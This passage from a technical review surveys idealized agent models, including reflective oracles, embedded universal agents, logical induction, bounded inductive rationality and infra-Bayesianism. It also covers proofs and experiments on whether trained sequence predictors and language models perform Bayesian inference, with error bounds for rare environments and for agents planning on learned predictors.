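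Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a solution in 2015, called a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold, even if the program consults the same oracle. It avoids paradoxes by answering at random in borderline cases. A version of AIXI with access to such an oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a later proof showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable.

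Meulemans and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend it to agents whose hypotheses are universes. A universe is a program that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent keeps a Bayesian mixture $\rho$ of universes and updates it after every action and every percept. From the mixture it can read off both a prediction of its own next action and a prediction of what the world will return. In the simplest version, the agent looks one step ahead and takes the action $a$ with the highest value of

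$$Q_\rho(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\rho(\cdot\mid h,a)}\big[(1-\gamma)\,r(e)+\gamma\,V_\rho(hae)\big],$$

where $h$ is the history, $e$ the next percept, $r(e)$ its reward and $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1. $V_\rho$ is the discounted reward to expect if the world and the agent both go on as $\rho$ predicts. Once the mixture has learned that the agent improves on its habits by one step, $V_\rho$ already includes that step, and looking one step further amounts to planning two steps ahead. Catt and colleagues had introduced this idea for an agent that keeps separate beliefs about itself and its environment. They needed an extra condition to prove that the process reaches full planning, and Meulemans and colleagues show that Solomonoff mixtures violate it. An agent that lengthens its lookahead over time doesn't need the condition.

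Their central theorem states that if $\rho$ gives some weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself, the agent's predictions of the whole future converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. If every agent in a group meets this condition, each ends up predicting the others correctly, including their predictions of it. In repeated games, such agents approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does what is best according to its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them.

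These equilibria include cooperation that standard game theory rules out. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0, defecting is better against any fixed choice by the opponent. But if an agent expects the other player to match its choice with probability $p$, whichever choice it makes, cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $p+3(1-p)$, so the agent cooperates if $p$ is above 3/4. A preference for short programs can support such a belief, because a universe with two copies of one agent takes roughly half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different agents of the same size. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior links the agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about its environment. They expect this to matter in practice, since many deployed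 AI agents share a foundation model.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. If they start with too little belief in their similarity, they always defect, which is also an equilibrium. Outside simple repeated games, the theorem narrows down the outcome even less, because for any deterministic policy there are beliefs that make it the best response. For example, an agent may believe that any departure from its routine would be evidence that it lives in a terrible universe. It will then never depart from the routine or discover its mistake, so its choices can be very poor even if it perfectly predicts what happens on the path it follows.

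The agents are still highly idealized. They are uncomputable, they update exactly, and their hypotheses are programs with access to an oracle. Meulemans and colleagues also construct a new oracle, which answers questions about the mixture $\rho$ itself, but agents that use it must all have the same prior and can look only a limited number of steps ahead. With either oracle, all the agents must share the same one, and their expectations agree because its answers were consistent from the start. Meulemans and colleagues think that any neural approximation will probably violate the condition on the true universe, and they don't know how much of the benefit would remain.

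They also leave open how an agent can safely change its own algorithm, as a coding agent might do by editing its scaffold. In 2012 Orseau and Ring proposed a model in which the agent is only a string of bits on the environment's tape, and the environment can overwrite those bits. Wyeth and Hutter say this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

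### Utility functions and missing probability

All of these agents still maximize a reward that the environment sends. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to every possible history of actions and percepts. The environment then only has to supply observations.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it in cycle $t$ is worth $1-1/t$. The agent should press it at some point, but waiting one more cycle is always slightly better. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring $u$ to be continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change the utility only slightly. They prove that an optimal policy exists under this condition.

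Using a general utility function also requires deciding how to interpret the missing probability that caused problems for joint AIXI. Suppose a hypothesis gives probability 0.6 to one observation and 0.3 to the only other one. The remaining 0.1 could be the chance that the interaction ends here, and most of the literature interprets it this way. The agent can then die, so $u$ must also assign a value to histories that stop. Martin, Everitt and Hutter found in an earlier paper that, under this interpretation, an agent whose rewards are all negative becomes suicidal because death is worth 0.

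On the other reading, the program has failed to make a prediction and the missing 0.1 is ignorance. The hypothesis then represents a credal set, a set of probability distributions compatible with it. Here the set contains every distribution that gives at least 0.6 to the first observation and at least 0.3 to the second. Credal sets come from the theory of imprecise probability, which deals with evidence too weak to determine a single probability. Wyeth and Hutter choose between actions using the Choquet integral, which in this setting equals the lowest expected utility over the credal set. If the two observations are worth 10 and 4, the worst case puts all the missing probability on the second, and the value is $0.6\times10+0.4\times4=7.6$. If the missing 0.1 is instead the probability of death, and death is worth 0, the value is 7.2.

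The two readings give the same values if all rewards are nonnegative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just like death. Otherwise they can lead to different choices. In one of the paper's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 50% chance in each cycle of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first cycle has a weight of 1/2, and each later cycle has half the weight of the one before. If ending means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If ending means ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 in every remaining cycle, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better choice.

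Interpreting missing probability as ignorance has a technical advantage. If a program can approach both the probabilities and a nonnegative, continuous utility from below, a program can also approach the Choquet value from below. This result can fail when missing probability means death. But Wyeth and Hutter note that the advantage does not directly make AIXI easier to compute, and that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Their agent also needs someone to supply the utility function $u$, and the theory doesn't explain how to derive it from a request in words.

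### Logical induction

Even when it knows the world and its goal, a real reasoner can be uncertain about what its own knowledge implies. The laws of probability don't allow for this. If a statement about the 87,653rd digit of π is true, it follows from arithmetic, so an ideal Bayesian must be as sure of it as of $1+1=2$. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to such statements before it can check them.

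"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and a probability of 30% means anyone may buy or sell the share for 30 cents. Every day the reasoner publishes new prices, while a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems. Traders are trading strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

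If the reasoner keeps pricing statements of the form "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, a trader who sells it one share for each $n$ pays out $1 about a tenth of the time and earns 20 cents per share on average. A logical inductor cannot allow this forever, so its price must approach 10 cents if no fast method predicts the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. They also show that its beliefs become consistent in the limit, and that it learns patterns among statements before the statements are proved, if a polynomial-time program can generate the patterns.

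The inductor can also hold beliefs about its own beliefs. One example is the statement "my price is below 50 cents". Traders should buy if its price is below 50 cents, since the statement is then true, and sell otherwise. No price would satisfy traders who switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. The definition therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that at some price they neither buy nor sell.

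Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, it makes no decisions, and its guarantees either hold only in the limit or come with poor bounds on how soon they take effect. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

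### Bounded inductive rationality

Maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities fails as a way to make decisions, because the agent would need to know what would happen if it took actions that it never takes. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid this problem by judging an agent only on the rewards it receives.

Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In round $t$ it picks an option, estimates its reward as $\alpha_t$, and receives a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$. The list might contain every program below a certain size or every program that meets a time limit. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

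- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has tested it, and the hypothesis has failed. A test is a round in which the agent took the recommended option. Over the set $M$ of test rounds, the hypothesis's record $\sum_{t\in M}(r_t-h_t)$ must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

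Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its remaining wealth. The winner determines the action, pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of wealth. Small allowances let them bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, but a second theorem shows that, except in trivial cases, the same amount is not enough. The agent is therefore never among its own hypotheses. This caused the trouble for joint AIXI, but the BRIA guarantees don't require realizability.

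If one option is always worth at least some easily computed amount, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of those amounts in the limit. The same holds for an option whose payoffs look random to any method the agent has time to run. When the choice is between a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π and a sure 0.6, it learns to take the 0.6. It can also handle a problem that an ideal Bayesian cannot. One option pays 1/2, and the other pays 1 only if the agent's program would choose the first. An agent that knew both values would always want to switch, so no consistent choice exists. A BRIA learns that the first option reliably pays 1/2 and ends up taking it almost every time.

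Each decision counts only for its immediate reward, not for its effects on later rounds. This is a serious limitation because the agent must test hypotheses that promise high rewards. If one recommends wiping a disk, the agent may have to try it, and the lost files don't count against that round's reward. When two BRIAs play a game against each other, they can settle on nearly any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, though the theory doesn't predict that they will cooperate.

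### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, also allows for hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Its basic kind of hypothesis is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over what follows an action, rather than the single distribution a Bayesian hypothesis gives. The agent then looks for the policy with the best worst case.

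Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give an example in which each hypothesis recommends one action in each state. The hypothesis is true if that action's expected reward, plus a bonus that depends on the next state, is at least some number. It places no constraints on the outcomes of other actions. For example, a hypothesis might be that running the tests before editing the code gives an average score of at least 0.7. This can be true even if the world is far too complex for the agent to simulate. A BRIA's hypotheses are similar in that each combines a recommendation with a promised reward.

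The main theorems bound the agent's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of what the best policy could have guaranteed if the agent had known the correct hypothesis from the start. They still assume a weak form of realizability, namely that the real world stays within one of the agent's sets. A wider set makes this assumption easier to satisfy, but a set that is too wide is of little use because its worst case is bad whatever the agent does. Regret reflects how much experience the agent needs but doesn't account for computing time, which is the subject of *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026).

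### Which assumptions each model drops

The table covers the main version of each model. None of them handles an agent that rewrites its own program.

| Model | Unlimited computation | Realizability | Agent separate from environment | Given reward | Exact Bayesian learning | Single optimal planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Self-predicting universal agents | Kept | Kept, with a larger class of hypotheses | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Partly dropped: several agents, sometimes with short lookahead |
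| AIXI with general utilities | Kept | Kept, or weakened if missing probability means ignorance | Kept | Replaced by a given utility function | Kept | Kept |
| Logical inductors | Dropped | Dropped | Partly dropped: beliefs about own beliefs | Makes no decisions | Dropped | Makes no decisions |
| Boundedly rational inductive agents | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Dropped: no lookahead |
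| Infra-Bayesian agents | Kept | Weakened | Kept in the regret bounds | Kept | Replaced by sets of distributions | Kept |

Bounded inductive rationality drops the most assumptions and comes closest to a bridging result. Its definition would cover a language-model agent that estimates its score before each task, and a tester could compare those estimates with the actual scores. But both conditions in the definition concern an infinite series of decisions, so no finite record can show whether an agent meets them. The guarantees have the same limitation, since they set no number of tasks after which the agent must be doing well.

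## Proofs that trained sequence predictors approximate Bayesian inference

A short proof shows that if training on text prediction fully reached its goal, the resulting language model would be a Bayesian mixture and its in-context learning would be Bayesian updating, even though developers don't program in a prior or a rule for revising beliefs. Ordinary training could therefore, in principle, satisfy one assumption of the ideal model, exact Bayesian learning. Real training only comes close, and researchers have recently studied how much that matters.

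### From log loss to a Bayesian mixture

Suppose each training sequence arises in two steps. A random draw selects an environment $\mu$ with probability $w_\mu$, and that environment then generates the sequence $x_{1:n}$. The network sees the sequence but not the environment. Taken together, the training sequences follow the distribution

$$\xi(x_{1:n})=\sum_\mu w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n}).$$

This has the same form as Solomonoff's mixture, with the frequencies of the environments as prior weights. The expected log loss of any predictor $\rho$ then splits into two terms:

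$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2\rho(x_{1:n})\big]=H(\xi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The entropy $H(\xi)$ is the loss that remains even for the best predictor. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log_2\big(\xi(x)/\rho(x)\big)$ over the training sequences. By Gibbs' inequality, it is never negative, and it is zero only if $\rho$ and $\xi$ are the same distribution. The mixture is therefore the only predictor with the lowest possible loss. Its prediction for the next symbol is

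$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\mu w_\mu(x_{<t})\,\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $w_\mu(x_{<t})$ is the weight that Bayes' rule assigns to $\mu$, which is its prior weight times the probability of the data so far under $\mu$, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%, and each training sequence records repeated flips of one coin drawn from the bag. Of 3,200 sequences, about 1,600 come from each kind. About 900 sequences from the first kind begin with two heads, as do about 100 from the second. Of these 1,000 sequences, about 675 + 25 = 700 continue with a third head. A predictor that must give the same probability of a third head for all 1,000 minimizes its log loss on that flip by giving the actual frequency, 70%.

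Bayes' rule gives the same number. Two heads raise the probability of the first kind of coin from 1/2 to 9/10, and $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.70$. The predicted probability of heads is 50% before any flips, 62.5% after one head and 73.2% after three. The network's weights stay the same at every step, and only its input grows. The proof doesn't show how the network computes these numbers. For these two coins, the network would only need to track the number of heads minus the number of tails.

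Ortega, Wang and colleagues set out this derivation for networks with memory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). They call the process meta-learning because training on many tasks produces a procedure for learning the next one. In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning in language models is implicit Bayesian inference, using a mixture of hidden Markov models as a stand-in for pretraining text. A hidden Markov model generates symbols from an unseen state that changes at random. The current review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), describes the trained network as an amortized Bayesian predictor, meaning that the heavy computation for inference happens in advance, during training.

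The coin example also shows why the result depends on realizability. If the trained network sees flips of a third coin that lands heads 90% of the time, its prediction rises towards 75% and stays there, because no coin in the bag fits better. Genewein and colleagues point out that prompting has the same limit. A prompt can shift nearly all the weight to any task that has some prior weight, but not to a task that has none.

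### Predictors that are only nearly optimal

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor $\rho$ whose average loss on the training distribution is at most $\eta$ bits above the mixture's, so that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)\leq\eta$. They measure its error in an environment $\mu$ by $S(\mu,\rho)$. At each step, they add up the squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities of the possible next symbols. $S$ is the expected sum of these over all steps. For the exact mixture, $S$ is of order $\log(1/w)$ at most, where $w$ is the environment's prior weight. For the approximate predictor,

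$$S(\mu,\rho)\;\leq\;\frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The constant is about 1.1. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.001 bits. If $w=2^{-10}$, the first term is 10 and $\eta/w$ is about 1, so the approximation has little effect. If $w=2^{-20}$, the first term doubles to 20, but $\eta/w$ rises to about 1,000. For comparison, a 50–50 guess about a bit that is really certain adds 1/2 to $S$.

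The second term grows so fast because training averages the loss over all environments. If an environment supplies one training sequence in a million, a failure there adds only a millionth of its size to the average loss.

Li and Teng also prove that the $\eta/w$ term is unavoidable, by worsening the mixture's predictions after a prefix that few training sequences share. They take an environment that always produces the same sequence of bits, and choose an opening stretch of that sequence to which the mixture gives a small probability $q$. After this prefix, they replace the next $N$ predictions along the sequence with 50–50 guesses and leave all other predictions unchanged. A training sequence reaches any given altered prediction with probability at most $q$, and the change adds at most one bit of loss there, so the average loss rises by at most $qN$. In the chosen environment, however,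 every sequence reaches all $N$ altered predictions. With $\eta=0.001$ and $q=2^{-20}$, $N$ can be 1,048, which adds 524 to the error in that environment.

The two bounds match when the prefix nearly identifies the environment, so that $q$ is about as small as $w$. Li and Teng prove that infinitely many such environments exist for the universal mixture, however small $\eta$ is. One example would be an obscure file format whose header opens one training sequence in a million. If a model guessed at random for a thousand bits after that header and matched the ideal mixture everywhere else, its average loss would rise by only about 0.001 bits. A low average loss therefore cannot rule out such predictors, though the construction doesn't show that gradient training produces them.

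If environments occur in proportion to their prior weights, the approximation's average excess error over the exact mixture is exactly $S(\xi,\rho)$, which is at most $\eta\ln2$, or about 0.0007 bits for $\eta=0.001$. Averaging the earlier bound would not give this result, because the prior-weighted average of $1/w$ equals the number of environments, which can be infinite. Li and Teng suggest that the contrast between this small average error and the weaker bound for rare environments helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but perform poorly in rare environments. The theorems are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it.

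Users will not present a model with tasks in the proportions of its training data. A further theorem covers any shift in which no environment becomes more than $C$ times as common as it was in training. The average error then exceeds that of a mixture built for the new proportions by at most

$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2,$$

which is of order $\log C+C\eta$. If $C=1$, this is the average-case bound. If all the use is in one environment, $C=1/w$ and the bound has the same order as the worst case. With $\eta=0.001$, it is about 12 for $C=1{,}000$ and about 900 for $C=1{,}000{,}000$.

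This gives developers a reason to include more examples of important but rare tasks. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training sequences comes from a family of tasks, the extra error on that family is of order $\log(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was in the original data. At 1% of training and $\eta=0.001$, the two terms are 6.6 and 0.1. The same calculation supports mixing old data into fine-tuning, where the old data's share, $1-\lambda$, limits the extra error on earlier tasks. Both arguments assume that the predictor still comes within $\eta$ of the ideal on the new mix.

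All these bounds are about predicting sequences that an environment generates, whereas an agent produces part of its own history.

### Why a universal prior, and why not

The size of these errors depends on how much weight the prior gives the true environment, and Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable environment. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trains networks on the output of random programs to approximate this prior. Solomonoff's prior favors short programs, and the argument for favoring them starts from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that data alone cannot justify any prediction.

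*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. Someone observes $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$ and has to predict $f(0)$. There are $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) that fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer, so a Bayesian who starts by considering all functions equally likely will still consider all 19 answers equally likely.

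Two functions fit the three points: $f(x)=x$, which gives the answer 0, and $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$ with arithmetic modulo 19, which gives 9. Most people would guess the first. Statistical learning theory recommends choosing from a small class of functions, to avoid fitting the data by accident. However, each function belongs to a class of only 361 functions, and the theory doesn't determine which class to use.

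Ortega and colleagues say that a learner acquires its biases through repeated exposure to tasks. But such meta-learning can teach a learner which functions to expect only if new tasks resemble the old ones, and the record of old tasks can't establish that they will. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies when each past problem is an observation and the next problem is the unknown. After any number of fully solved problems, every possible function for the next one remains consistent with the record, in equal numbers.

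Ebtekar and colleagues propose a preference for what is accessible from the learner's "information vantage point", meaning everything it can already look up. For an AI program with a command line, this includes its own code, the files on its disks and the web pages it can download. A method is accessible if a short program can produce it with the help of this information, so an installed software library is accessible but next year's share prices are not. Let $q$ now stand for the available information and $M^q$ for Solomonoff's mixture over programs that can consult it. On any data $x$, and against any rival predictor $\mu_p$ with code $p$,

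$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\leq\;\mathrm{MI}^q(p:x)+c,$$

where $L$ is total log loss, $c$ depends only on the reference computer, and $\mathrm{MI}^q(p:x)$ is the information about $x$ that $p$ contains and $q$ does not. Apart from the constant, a rival can do better only by having part of the answer built in. The theorem makes no assumption about how the data arise. It doesn't promise that $M^q$ will predict well, only that no realistic alternative will do much better.

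The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg doubts that any such prior deserves to be called universal. In *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), he first considers predictors that succeed whenever a computable process generates the data. This condition is very broad, but it is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. The alternative is to assume nothing about the data and compare the mixture only with computable predictors, since those are the ones people could run. The mixture's total loss then exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, on every sequence. But the mixture isn't computable, so it is not one of the predictors people could run.

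An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that this conflict has no solution. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. The predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, while someone who knew the rule would have none. Leike and Hutter's proof that no program can choose AIXI's actions has the same structure. A language model is also a computable predictor, so such a sequence exists for it, although the sequence may be nothing like the text the model receives in practice.

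Ebtekar and colleagues accept that no program can compute $M^q$ or approximate it well, and their analysis ignores limits on computing time. Their theorem therefore describes the best possible use of data by a learner with unlimited computation, and its guarantee doesn't apply to language models. They mention some evidence that neural networks favour simple functions. For instance, a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. It isn't yet known whether this bias extends to short programs in general.

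Approximation also makes the choice of reference computer matter more. Suppose switching computers changes the length of an environment's shortest program by at most $c$ bits. If Li and Teng's predictor is trained with one computer's prior and tested with the other's, their bound on the average excess error is of order $c+4^c\eta$. With $c=10$ and $\eta=0.001$, $4^c\eta$ is about 1,000.

### What is unknown about a deployed model

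The log-loss derivation works with whatever prior weights the training data imply and doesn't require a universal prior, so it could apply to a model trained only on text written by people. To use Li and Teng's bounds on such a model, we would need to know $\eta$ and the prior weight of the environment it faces, both of which are unknown.

Developers can measure a model's log loss on new text, but this is the sum of $H(\xi)$ and $\eta$, and separating them would require the entropy of the training distribution, which nobody can calculate for internet text. The excess $\eta$ also accumulates over the sequence. If a model lost only 0.01 bits per token more than the ideal mixture, $\eta$ would reach 1,000 bits over 100,000 tokens. In an environment with $w=2^{-10}$, the bound on $S$ would then be over a million. Since $S$ cannot exceed 2 per token, or 200,000 in total, the theorem would be true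 but uninformative about this model.

The prior weights are just as hard to determine. A coin is an obvious environment, but Genewein and colleagues note that nobody has a good definition of a "task" for internet-scale text, so it is unclear which environments the training data cover and how much weight each one has. The derivation also applies only to log loss on sampled sequences. Reinforcement learning after pretraining has a different objective, so the proof gives no reason to expect the final model to be as close to the mixture as the pretrained model was, let alone closer.

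### Tests of whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Even without $\eta$ and $w$, experimenters can check whether a network updates as a Bayesian would. They can do this most cleanly with artificial data for which they can calculate the exact mixture. Genewein and colleagues report close matches for several such sources, including coin flips whose bias changes at unannounced times. On sequences of 256 flips, the total loss of trained networks differed from that of the exact Bayesian algorithm by around 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Large networks also matched context-tree weighting, the exact mixture that MC-AIXI-CTW uses as its predictor, on data from the class of sources it mixes over.

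Trained predictors can abruptly stop approximating Bayesian inference outside their training conditions. When experimenters trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols from that class and tested them on sequences of 1,024, the transformers failed badly, while an older type of recurrent network got worse only gradually. Context-tree weighting works at any length. Li and Teng's bounds for finite training data assume that test sequences are the same length as training sequences, and their paper lists longer test sequences as an open problem.

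Correct predictions don't always show that a network has the right beliefs. Someone sure that a coin is fair predicts a 50% chance of heads on the first flip, and so does someone sure that it has either two heads or two tails but who doesn't know which. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) separate such cases in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* by having a network continue a sequence many times. The share of heads in each long continuation is one sample from the network's belief about the coin's chance of heads.

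The small transformer had been trained on coins with every bias equally likely. With an empty prompt, the sampled biases were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, close to the training prior. After 5 heads and 27 tails, they closely followed the exact Bayesian posterior, which is centred near 18%.

A trained network's implicit prior can differ from the distribution in its training data. Suppose a network trains on flips from a fixed set of coins. To minimize its loss, it must memorize those coins' biases and give all other biases zero probability. Earlier experiments found that when the set is large enough, transformers behave as if any bias were possible. With sets of intermediate size, they first generalize this way, then shift to memorizing as training continues. Aswadi and colleagues find both patterns in the networks' beliefs as well as in their predictions. Generalizing departs from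 the training optimum, but it improves the network's predictions for coins outside the training set. A bound on $\eta$ limits how far a network's predictions differ from the mixture's on the training distribution, but it doesn't determine whether that difference helps or hurts on other data.

For language, researchers cannot calculate the exact mixture, so they look for its signs. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive how fast a Bayesian's predictions should improve with the number of examples $n$. If all the examples are identical, and task $m$ has prior weight $w_m$ and gives such an example probability $P_m$, the probability of the next one is

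$$\frac{\sum_m w_m P_m^{\,n+1}}{\sum_m w_m P_m^{\,n}}.$$

With two coins and a run of heads, this gives the earlier 50%, 62.5%, 70% and 73.2%. Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on data from five hidden Markov models, the kind of data Xie and colleagues had introduced. They fitted a version of this curve to the first 5% of the results and used it to predict the rest. Its error was 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 6.2% for the best of three formulas without a Bayesian basis. The fitted priors were roughly uniform, like those in the training data. But when they fitted the formulas to all the results, the Bayesian one did no better than the others, so the shape of the curve is only modest evidence of Bayesian updating.

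*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested pretrained language models of up to about 12 billion parameters. Every model initially favoured heads. Models without instruction tuning mostly gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Including example flips in the prompt worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not remove the error completely.

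Gupta and colleagues then switched the coin's bias from 75% heads to 25% halfway through 100 flips. A standard Bayesian calculation, which counts all flips equally, did not explain the models' predictions. A version that gradually discounts old flips fit almost perfectly in some cases. They conclude that the models' errors come mainly from poor priors rather than faulty updating. But a Bayesian who thought the coin might change would also discount old flips, so the result is compatible with exact updating from an unknown prior. This makes the Bayesian hypothesis hard to refute unless a test works for many priors at once.

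Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used such a test. If the order of the data doesn't matter, as with flips of a single coin, a Bayesian who has seen $n$ flips must satisfy

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n})=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n})\quad\text{for every } k.$$

After seeing 50 real flips of a coin, a model can predict flip 51 directly, or it can invent flips 51 to 74 and then predict flip 75. Under the martingale property, the second prediction, averaged over many invented sequences, should match the first, because invented flips contain no new information about the coin.

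Falck and colleagues compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models with a reference Bayesian model, using coins that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. Given 50 flips, most models stayed within the reference's 95% interval when they generated 25 more, with the main exception being GPT-4 on two of the three coins. Deviations were more common when the models generated 100 flips. With draws from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on invented patient records written in words. The largest GPT-3 model did better on the coins than its two successors. Falck and colleagues think the successors' instruction tuning may explain this.

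They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They also point out that small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of departing from Bayesian behaviour at each step would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. The models are now several generations old, so their scores may not carry over to current ones.

The test also assumes the model treats the order of the data as irrelevant. If its training text led it to predict trends or streaks, it could fail the test while applying Bayes' rule exactly to its own hypotheses. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses a related property that doesn't need this assumption. Before seeing new evidence, a Bayesian cannot expect its confidence in a claim to rise or fall on average, so the direction of a belief change should not be predictable from the starting belief. The score measures how well the starting belief predicts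 the change, so it can be used on a model's written reasoning as well as on coin flips.

Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, so the failures Falck and colleagues found show how far real models are from that optimum. If they are right, the theorem still holds, but training on log loss is not enough to conclude that a deployed model updates like a Bayesian.

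## What is proved about an agent that acts on a learned predictor

The bounds for trained predictors do not yet cover an agent's own choices. An agent that plans with a predictor compares the predicted results of several actions and takes the action that looks best, so its choices determine which predictions matter.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives an example in which a predictor with very small average error leads an agent to the worst available choices. The agent chooses left or right 20 times, then receives a reward of either 1 or 0. The probability of reward is 1/4 for 20 lefts in a row and 1/2 for every other sequence. The predictor assigns the correct probability to every other sequence, but assigns 3/4 to 20 lefts. If the choices in its training data were random, only about one episode in a million contained that sequence, so the mistake adds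 less than a millionth of a bit to the predictor's average log loss. A planner that maximizes predicted reward will still choose 20 lefts every time, because it picks the sequence with the highest prediction, even when that prediction is high only because it is wrong.

### Two kinds of rarity

In Suwandi's model, each training episode starts by drawing an environment $\mu$ with probability $w_\mu$. A fixed behaviour policy $\beta$ then takes a limited number of actions, and the predictor $\rho$ learns to predict the environment's response to each. The main assumption is that $\rho$'s total log loss on the responses in an episode is, on average, at most $\eta$ bits higher than that of the exact Bayesian mixture $\xi$. Li and Teng made the same assumption for passive prediction. Here the agent later follows a different policy $\pi$, and the question is how accurate the predictor remains.

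The answer depends on coverage, meaning how well the training data represent the situations the agent meets in use. Suwandi measures it with the coefficient

$$\kappa=\max_{h,a}\frac{P^{\pi}_{\xi}(h,a)}{P^{\beta}_{\xi}(h,a)},$$

where $P(h,a)$ is the probability of reaching history $h$ and then taking action $a$. If $\beta$ opens one episode in 100 with a certain command and $\pi$ always does, $\kappa$ is at least 100. If $\beta$ never uses the command, $\kappa$ is infinite. When the agent follows $\pi$, the predictor's excess log loss is at most $\kappa\eta$.

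That bound is an average over environments. In a particular environment $\mu$, the relevant ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P^{\pi}_{\mu}(h,a)}{P^{\beta}_{\xi}(h,a)}=\frac{P^{\pi}_{\xi}(h,a)}{P^{\beta}_{\xi}(h,a)}\times\frac{w_\mu(h)}{w_\mu}.$$

The policy ratio compares how often $\pi$ and $\beta$ reach this point. The other factor, the task evidence, is how much the history has raised the weight of $\mu$ above its prior. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest value of the product of these two factors. In this environment, the approximation then adds an error of at most $(\ln 2)\,\Gamma\eta$, measured in the squared differences that Li and Teng use.

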